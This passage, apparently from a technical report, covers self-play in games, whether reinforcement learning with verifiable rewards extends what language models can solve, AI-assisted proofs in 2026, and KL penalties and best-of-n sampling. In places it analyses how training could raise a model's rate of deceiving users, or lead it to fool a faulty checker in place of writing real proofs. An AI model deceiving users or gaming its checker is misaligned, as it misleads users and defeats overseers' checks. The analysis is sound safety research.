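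### Other games and new concepts

Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same loop to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess engine, Stockfish, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the self-play games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

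During training, AlphaZero also came to play all twelve of the most common human openings often. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many close matches to human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network that were absent before training. As in Go, self-play led to some of the same ideas that people had found, because those ideas help win games.

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's other ideas, the ones people don't have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that it had rejected, and solved

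$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected lines. The solution $v$ is a direction that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every move. Minimising the sum of its absolute entries favours a direction with few nonzero entries.

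They then kept only some of these directions. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning an AI system without the concept improved faster on relevant positions after training on examples of it.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes several moves and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

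Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Four people are too few to measure the effect's size, and some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The teachability test also removed any concept that another AI system couldn't easily learn, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

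If the imitation ceiling is the human record, self-play passed it in chess and Go. People then studied the results, which added to the record and raised the ceiling. A model trained on the games of players who have learned from AlphaZero could pick up some of its ideas by imitating people.

### Imitating an engine

A network can also learn by imitating a machine directly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions, but not the moves, from ten million human chess games. Stockfish 16 then estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network trained to predict them had 270 million parameters. It played by estimating the value of each legal move and choosing the best, without looking any further ahead.

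In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, on a different scale, it reached 2299 and its teacher reached 2711. With that gap, the teacher should score about 91 points in 100 games against the network. For some of the network's results, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish confirm clearly winning positions and choose among the winning moves.

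Ruoss and colleagues write that this method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplies the answers, and they regard this as a safety advantage over self-play. The trained model plays far better than the people whose games supplied the positions, but it does not surpass the engine, just as Leela-CF was limited by its teacher.

The teacher's choices are also less informative than its evaluations. In a test with a smaller network, a model trained only on Stockfish's best moves solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while one trained on the value of every legal move solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues found that most of the difference came from the amount of data, since each position has about 29 legal moves but only one best move. Human records almost never include a careful score for every rejected option, so a system that imitates people learns much less from each decision.

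Self-play gives a network a training target that keeps improving. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela Chess Zero network trained through self-play with search reaches grandmaster level even when it plays without search. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, an earlier Leela network that played its preferred move without search was rated 2292, about the same as the network that learned from Stockfish. With 400 search simulations per move, the Leela network was rated 2858. Self-play can then train the network on those stronger moves, while a network that learns from a fixed engine has nothing better to learn from once it has caught up.

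### When self-play needed human examples

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A player sees only part of the map, takes thousands of actions in a game, and has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called AlphaStar that plays the game.

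DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded StarCraft II games by players in roughly the top fifth, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting agent had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players but about 2,500 points below the players it had most recently imitated. Under the game's rating formula, it would almost never beat them. Compounding errors are a likely cause of the gap.

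Reinforcement learning then raised AlphaStar's ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three factions it played. This put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, but about 180 players could still have been rated higher. So unlike the Go and chess programs, AlphaStar didn't clearly pass the best humans.

In StarCraft II, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without improving overall, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar for 44 days against a league of almost 900 players, mostly saved versions of itself and of other agents trained to find its weaknesses.

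Human data was necessary because exploration was difficult. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft requires a long sequence of correct actions, so small random changes to its play are very unlikely to produce a good air strategy. The reward also discourages the first steps towards one, because an agent that builds aircraft but uses them badly will lose more often.

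Vinyals and colleagues used the human games in three ways. Reinforcement learning started from the imitation network, a KL penalty discouraged the agent from moving far from that network, and the agent sometimes earned extra reward for following a building order from a human game. They compared these in a smaller experiment, with ratings on a separate scale:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
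| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning started from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for human building orders | 1540 |

Without human data, reinforcement learning did far worse than plain imitation. Starting from imitation and optimising freely gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty for departing from human behaviour gained another 380, so in this case staying near human play made the agent stronger. The experiment was much shorter than the full training, so it leaves open whether an agent trained for far longer would have managed without human data.

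AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to exploit this, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to what it had learned from human games. Agents for the negotiation game Diplomacy also stay close to human play, partly because they have to cooperate with people.

### What games leave out

AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. If a business strategy took a year to show results, the same number of trials would take 4.9 million company-years. A simulated company would be faster, but the system would learn to succeed in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong. Even in StarCraft, Vinyals and colleagues avoided search partly because they would have had to predict what would happen using imperfect models of the game.

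Winning is also the whole purpose of a game of Go, so a reward for winning leaves nothing out. Even in chess, it is easy to leave something out. Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced win the same score of 100%, whether the win was three moves away or thirty. Their network sometimes switched between winning plans, and occasionally drew or lost as a result. They fixed the problem by using Stockfish to choose a move. A person who asks an AI system to run a hospital well would have to specify far more than this, and no stronger system exists to correct what they leave out.

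A game also has a fixed list of legal moves, none of which changes the rules or how the game is scored, but an AI system that works on a computer or in a company may be able to change how people measure its success. Self-play automatically provides an opponent of the right strength, while someone trying to cure a disease has no opponent to practise against.

None of these programs became generally capable. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each, and a network that has learned chess can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. So games are strong evidence that optimising for outcomes can take a program far past human ability, but only on tasks with exact rules and a clear result.

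Games provide even less evidence about human values. AlphaZero rediscovered human chess concepts because they help it win, and self-play might rediscover some human norms for the same reason. In a bargaining game with repeated deals, for example, self-play could teach a system to keep its promises if other players stop dealing with those who break them. But when breaking a promise would increase the system's reward, the same training would teach the system to break it.

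## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can often check just as reliably whether a maths answer is right or a piece of code works. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on such checks. OpenAI and DeepSeek used it to train o1 and R1, two early models that reason at length before they answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models much better at maths and programming, but researchers disagree about why. It might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero. Or it might only make the model more likely to write the kind of good solution it already wrote occasionally. If so, the pretrained model, which learned by imitation, could already solve, at least occasionally, every problem the trained model can.

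### One attempt or many

The usual training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.
4. The updated model moves on to other problems, and the loop repeats.

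Nobody shows the model a worked solution, so training can only reinforce solutions that the model wrote itself.

To find out whether this extends what a model can solve, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model solves a particular problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

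$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60% of the problems 70% of the time and never solves the others. On a single attempt, the score rises from 5% to 42%. If a problem counts as solved when any of 128 attempts is correct, the base model scores 99.9% and the trained model 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

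*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared language models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but on the maths tests the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

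On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong school students, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because code has to pass every test.

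They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own, which suggests that training had selected among solutions the base model could already produce. But this measurement used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

Their conclusion applies to RLVR as developers practised it at the time, on fairly small models. They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result.

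### When every attempt fails

A common algorithm for RLVR, called GRPO, judges each attempt against the others on the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the score of attempt $i$, called its advantage, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of that attempt, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of attempts with a negative advantage.

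If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a success in a group of eight only 0.8% of the time, so the model rarely learns from the problems that would extend its abilities.

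The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of this argument, which holds that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answer. Read literally, that condition almost never holds, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many attempts the developer can run and whether the reward gives partial credit.

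Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that large-$k$ scores are biased against RLVR. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its true success rate may be around 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions, which can make it lose others.

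In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, four times as much training raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two harder tests. Pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Pass@256 still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

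When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This is consistent with the formula because they had changed the reward. A wrong answer earned −1, and they did not cancel this penalty by comparing each wrong answer with the others. Training therefore made the eight failed solutions less probable, which left more probability for other solutions.

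A refined version of their method gives most weight to problems that the model hasn't yet solved. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. That AIME has only 30 problems, so the model gained three. On the three larger tests, the refined method ended within half a point of the base model. The evidence that it prevents a drop in pass@256 is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it produces a gain.

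### Extending the reach

The strongest evidence that RL can teach something new comes from an artificial puzzle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a new programming language and new kinds of puzzle for it, so that the solutions could not have been in any training text. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

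Ordinary RLVR failed here too, because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved a little and stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Next, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved 100% of the test puzzles.

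The model acquired an ability it had effectively lacked, without a teacher supplying solutions. People did supply the partial credit that led it towards complete solutions. Programming suits this approach because a program can pass some tests and fail others, while a maths answer is usually either right or wrong. In related experiments with simulated bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions of the tasks and combinations of skills, but did poorly when a task called for a different kind of solution.

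Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models with RL for much longer than usual. The longer training expanded what the models could do on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles with pictures made of letters.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest how reach could shrink at first and grow later. In a simplified model of training, the push on an option is its probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. Method A leads to the right answer half the time, method B never does and method C always does. The model chooses A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1%. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the push is 0.120 on A and 0.007 on C. Training promotes A about 16 times as strongly as C, although C is better, because the model seldom tries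 C.

Now suppose that A has risen to 98.5% and C is still at 1%. The average success rate is slightly above 50%, so A is a little worse than average. Training now pushes A down while still pushing C up, so the model moves from A to C. Yao and colleagues call these stages exploitation and exploration, and conclude that longer training can recover and extend what early training loses.

This works only if C is still common enough for the model to try it. If early training has reduced it to one attempt in a million, groups of eight will almost never include it. That may be why Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that reach shrank during training, while it grew in ProRL, which used longer and more carefully controlled training. Yao and colleagues suggest learning only from below-average attempts, which preserves more of the base model's variety.

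Cai and colleagues tried to deal with groups that had no successes by bringing in a teacher. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems near the edge of its ability. Then they chose ten that it rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, and trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to these 20. After that, they used ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They did all this three times with each of five models.

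Averaged over five models and three maths tests, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. With plain RLVR it fell by 0.5. That small average hides large changes in both directions. Plain RLVR raised pass@256 in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test, lowered it in six and left it the same in two. For example:

| Model and test | Base model | Plain RLVR | Teacher examples and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
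| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Plain RLVR extended Qwen3's reach further than the method with a teacher did on two of the three tests, but less far on the third, AIME 2024.

In 538 cases, a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after training with the teacher's examples and RL. Some would have changed by luck, since a model with a one in 256 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time. But luck should also make some solvable problems unsolvable, and the published totals imply that this happened in only 38 cases.

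The main comparison changed both the teaching and the choice of RL problems, so it can't separate their effects. But the model learned new solution methods by imitating a teacher, and RL then made them reliable. Yue and colleagues found something similar: a small model that had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 beat the base model at every $k$. In both cases the student surpassed its own starting point, which is easier than surpassing what any teacher could have shown it.

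### Small gains over many steps

A model that becomes more reliable at each step of a task may be able to complete the whole task for the first time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves 17% of such problems without gaining a new skill at any step.

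One experiment used four invented systems of algebra, so the model could not have seen the rules in its training text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) covered only single operations, while the tests required chains of two to five. After training, the models solved chains they could not solve before, and their success rates on single steps predicted those on chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training raised average performance but made the models worse at some problems.

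The effect grows quickly with length. On a 20-step proof, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time succeeds once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds once in eight. No developer could run enough attempts for the first model to catch up, so at this length the gain in reliability is, in practice, a new ability. The tests in which base models overtook trained ones used problems short enough to solve within a few hundred attempts.

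This calculation assumes the model can already do each step some of the time. If one step needs an idea the model never has, becoming more reliable at the other 19 does not help.

### Getting the gain by sampling alone

If RLVR mainly favours solutions that the base model already finds probable, a better way of sampling from the base model should give much of the same gain. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to a power. Karan and Du applied the power to whole answers instead, so that an answer with probability $p(x)$ is sampled in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, and $\alpha = 4$ worked best.

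Suppose a model can write only three answers: AB with probability 40%, and BA and BB with 30% each. Its first letter is B 60% of the time. Low-temperature sampling that raises each letter's probability to the fourth power and rescales picks B first 84% of the time, so it writes AB only 16% of the time. Applying the same power to whole answers produces AB 61% of the time. A program that sharpens one token at a time may choose an opening that is likely only because it leads to many mediocre answers.

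Nobody can list every possible answer to a maths problem, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. A program has the model write a block of text, picks a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the rewrite according to how probable the model finds each version. It does this ten times per block. The method uses no training and no checker. On one model, the results for a single final answer were:

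| Method | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched RLVR on maths and science and beat it on programming, which the RL training had not covered. Unlike RLVR, it did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. It required nearly nine times as many tokens per answer, although *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy. Low-temperature sampling alone achieves two-thirds of RLVR's gain on maths, so power sampling adds less than its improvement over the base model suggests.

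The gain from power sampling largely disappears on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised the model's pass@1, the rate at which a single attempt is correct, from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most probable token, and it made the model more likely to repeat itself or never give a final answer.

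They then looked for the places where RLVR had changed the model's choices. The base model wrote the answer, but they substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
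| Base model with the trained model's token at about 4% of positions | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

These few tokens recovered 90% of the gain. The word "Alright", which usually opens the trained model's answers, recovered about a third of it, presumably because the base model associates that opening with a careful style of working. The trained model's tokens also made the base model's answers almost twice as long. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect, so much of what RL taught the model was when to change course.

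The experiment supports the view that most of the skill comes from pretraining, since the base model wrote 96% of each successful answer. But the base model did not make the other 4% of choices by itself, and sharpening its probabilities did not produce them. A few choices can also redirect everything that follows. A model may therefore agree with its human-trained base model on nearly every token and still reach a different answer in maths or behave differently, which matters just as much.

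Studies of the models' internal activity also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were undetectable early in RL training and clearly active by the end. It interprets them as abilities that RLVR built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed which answers a model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns a few reasoning features and the second a single kind of error. The 13 features may also have existed all along in a form too weak to detect early in training.

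### How much of a proof comes from pretraining

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes tries to estimate how much pretraining contributes. He imagines asking a language model for a difficult proof and guesses the probability of a correct answer at each stage of its training. He describes the figures as somewhat made up.

One can express each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

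| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes concludes that current language models get their abilities mainly by imitating people, and that later training mostly favours some of the resulting patterns over others. He adds that RLVR uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates to the model's weights.

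Before pretraining, a model outputs random tokens, so rewarding it for correct proofs would not improve it, because it would never write one. But most of the 156 bits in the estimate are needed to write mathematical English at all, and a wrong proof requires nearly as many of them as a correct one.

The bit count is also a poor guide to practical importance. Suppose that in the earlier 20-step proof, an untrained model would get each step right by chance once in ten billion attempts, a pretrained model 30% of the time, and a model after RLVR 90% of the time. Pretraining again supplies 95% of the bits, yet RLVR raises the success rate on the whole proof from one in 29 billion attempts to one in eight.

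The figures are even more worrying for values. If a base model would deceive a user in 1% of some kind of situation, and the reward favoured deception there, a gain of 4.9 bits would raise that rate to 30%. A small share of the total optimisation is therefore enough to change what a model usually does. Users' protection depends on whether the reward favours bad behaviour and how much of that behaviour the model has learned from human text.

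Byrnes warned in 2025 that his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers scaled up RLVR enough, and that people should then worry more about deception.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. In August, according to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge announced a solution, written with Claude, to a long-standing question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. In September, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which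 describe fluid flow, can break down.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude with a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

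These results go beyond the best individual mathematician and everything people had proved, so a system that starts from human text can exceed the human record. They don't show that imitation alone would have been enough, because the systems that produced them combine pretraining, reinforcement learning, long searches and, in several cases, an expert's guidance.

The companies have published more about the searches than about the training. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. The model did not prove the hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, but it raised the share of those zeros known to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the argument and traced its relation to earlier human work, and another employee and Claude put it in a form a computer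 could check. Anthropic presented the result as a model taking mathematicians' ideas further.

A blog post by MindStudio, a software company, gives a more detailed but secondhand account of that attempt. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician mostly told the model to keep going. The model started 60 copies of itself as assistants, wrote 31 million tokens and tried about 650 approaches that failed before one worked.

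If that account is right, the search was a practical use of pass@k. An approach that succeeds once in 650 attempts will almost certainly fail on a single try, but 650 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. A proof checker can then pick out the success without anyone reading the failures. The ability to solve a problem occasionally, which Yue and colleagues used only to measure a model's limits, is then useful in itself. A model that RLVR has made more reliable but less varied could therefore be worse at this kind of search. The attempts were probably not independent, though, because a system that reviews its failures can choose better approaches later.

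People also contributed ideas, and how much is sometimes in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he said in remarks quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

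A company could measure what reinforcement learning contributed by giving the base model behind one of these systems the same assistants, checker and budget, and comparing the results. Without such a comparison, the proofs don't settle the dispute about RLVR, because they fit both the view that it creates new abilities and the view that it makes existing ones reliable enough for very long arguments.

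The sceptics had left room for results like these. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to RLVR as it then was, and Byrnes allowed for a change if RLVR grew. Byrnes's other argument, that language models can't build new conceptual frameworks, is harder to judge against a proof of this kind. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof had no accompanying paper at first and that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, but it may or may not contain a new framework that nobody has yet recognised.

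Mathematicians write proofs partly so that other people can understand them, so a model that imitates mathematicians should pick up some of that habit. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct. If developers reward the model only for passing that test, training won't favour readable proofs over unreadable ones, and the model may lose the habit.

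## Keeping an optimiser close to human behaviour

When a reward leaves something out, such as whether people can read a proof, training on it can wear away habits that a model learned from people. One remedy is to reward results but also penalise the model for moving away from human-like behaviour. Vinyals and colleagues used such a penalty to help AlphaStar explore, and it might also protect human habits that a reward ignores. The hope is that the model will get better results than any person would while behaving in ways that a person might.

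### A price on leaving the base policy

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective behind most of these methods as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is its reward. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The number $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of KL divergence from it. The objective has an exact solution:

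$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At the crossroads, 20% of drivers turn left, which is quicker. If turning left earns a reward of 1 and turning right earns 0, the best policy turns left 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.2$. The drivers' habits matter less as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls. But a road that no driver takes stays unused at any $\beta$ above zero, because multiplying a probability of zero gives zero.

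The solution also keeps the base model's proportions among responses that earn the same reward. Suppose a base model writes nine readable correct proofs for every unreadable one, and a checker gives both kinds a reward of 1. With the penalty, the best policy still writes nine readable proofs for every unreadable one. Without it, a policy that writes only unreadable proofs scores just as well, so nothing in the objective stops training from drifting there. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at $\beta = 0$ the objective no longer refers to the base model, so the trained model may lose abilities it had before.

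Keeping the proportions helps only if good responses are the common ones. In the 20-step proof example, the base model succeeds once in 29 billion attempts. Suppose it also produces a text that fools a faulty checker once in a million attempts. Both earn a reward of 1, so the best policy fools the checker 29,000 times for every real proof, however strong the penalty. The penalty favours honest responses on easy tasks, where most human-like successes are honest, but it favours tricks on tasks where honest successes are rarer than tricks, as may be the case far beyond the base model's ability.

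The penalty therefore can't replace a good reward, although it can partly make up for a bad one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without it. With an ordinary learned reward, the policy did much worse without the penalty, because it found responses that the reward wrongly scored highly. With a reward designed not to overestimate responses, the policy did better without the penalty, which had limited its improvement by keeping it near the reference policy.

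### Picking the best of many attempts

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler method that needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. A response can be returned only if it is among the $n$ samples, so the method makes any particular response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

Researchers had long used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value. For example, if a model answers yes or no with equal probability and yes earns more reward, best-of-1,000 nearly always answers yes. Its KL divergence from the model is then about $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, but the formula gives 5.9. The formula is accurate when nearly all the samples differ, as long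 pieces of text usually do.

They also proved that the chosen response outscores a fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. The two limits look like this:

| Attempts | Highest possible KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

The 5.9 nats cover the whole response, so a response of 1,000 tokens averages less than 0.006 nats per token. The text would therefore look much like the model's ordinary writing, even though it was the best of 1,000 attempts.

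*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning limited to a KL divergence of $\Delta$ nats from the reference model, setting $n = e^{\Delta}$ to match the two. By this conversion, a KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000 attempts, and 20 nats to the best of about 485 million. Nobody would sample that many responses to one prompt, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning can use such a budget without drawing those samples.

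Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-$n$ won more comparisons than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same distance from the reference. Developers can also train a new model to imitate the winning responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. If they then repeat the process with the new model as the reference, the constraint to stay close to human behaviour weakens. Each round of best-of-1,000 can make a response up to 1,000 times as likely, so three rounds can make it up to a billion times as likely.

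### Choosing at random from the top

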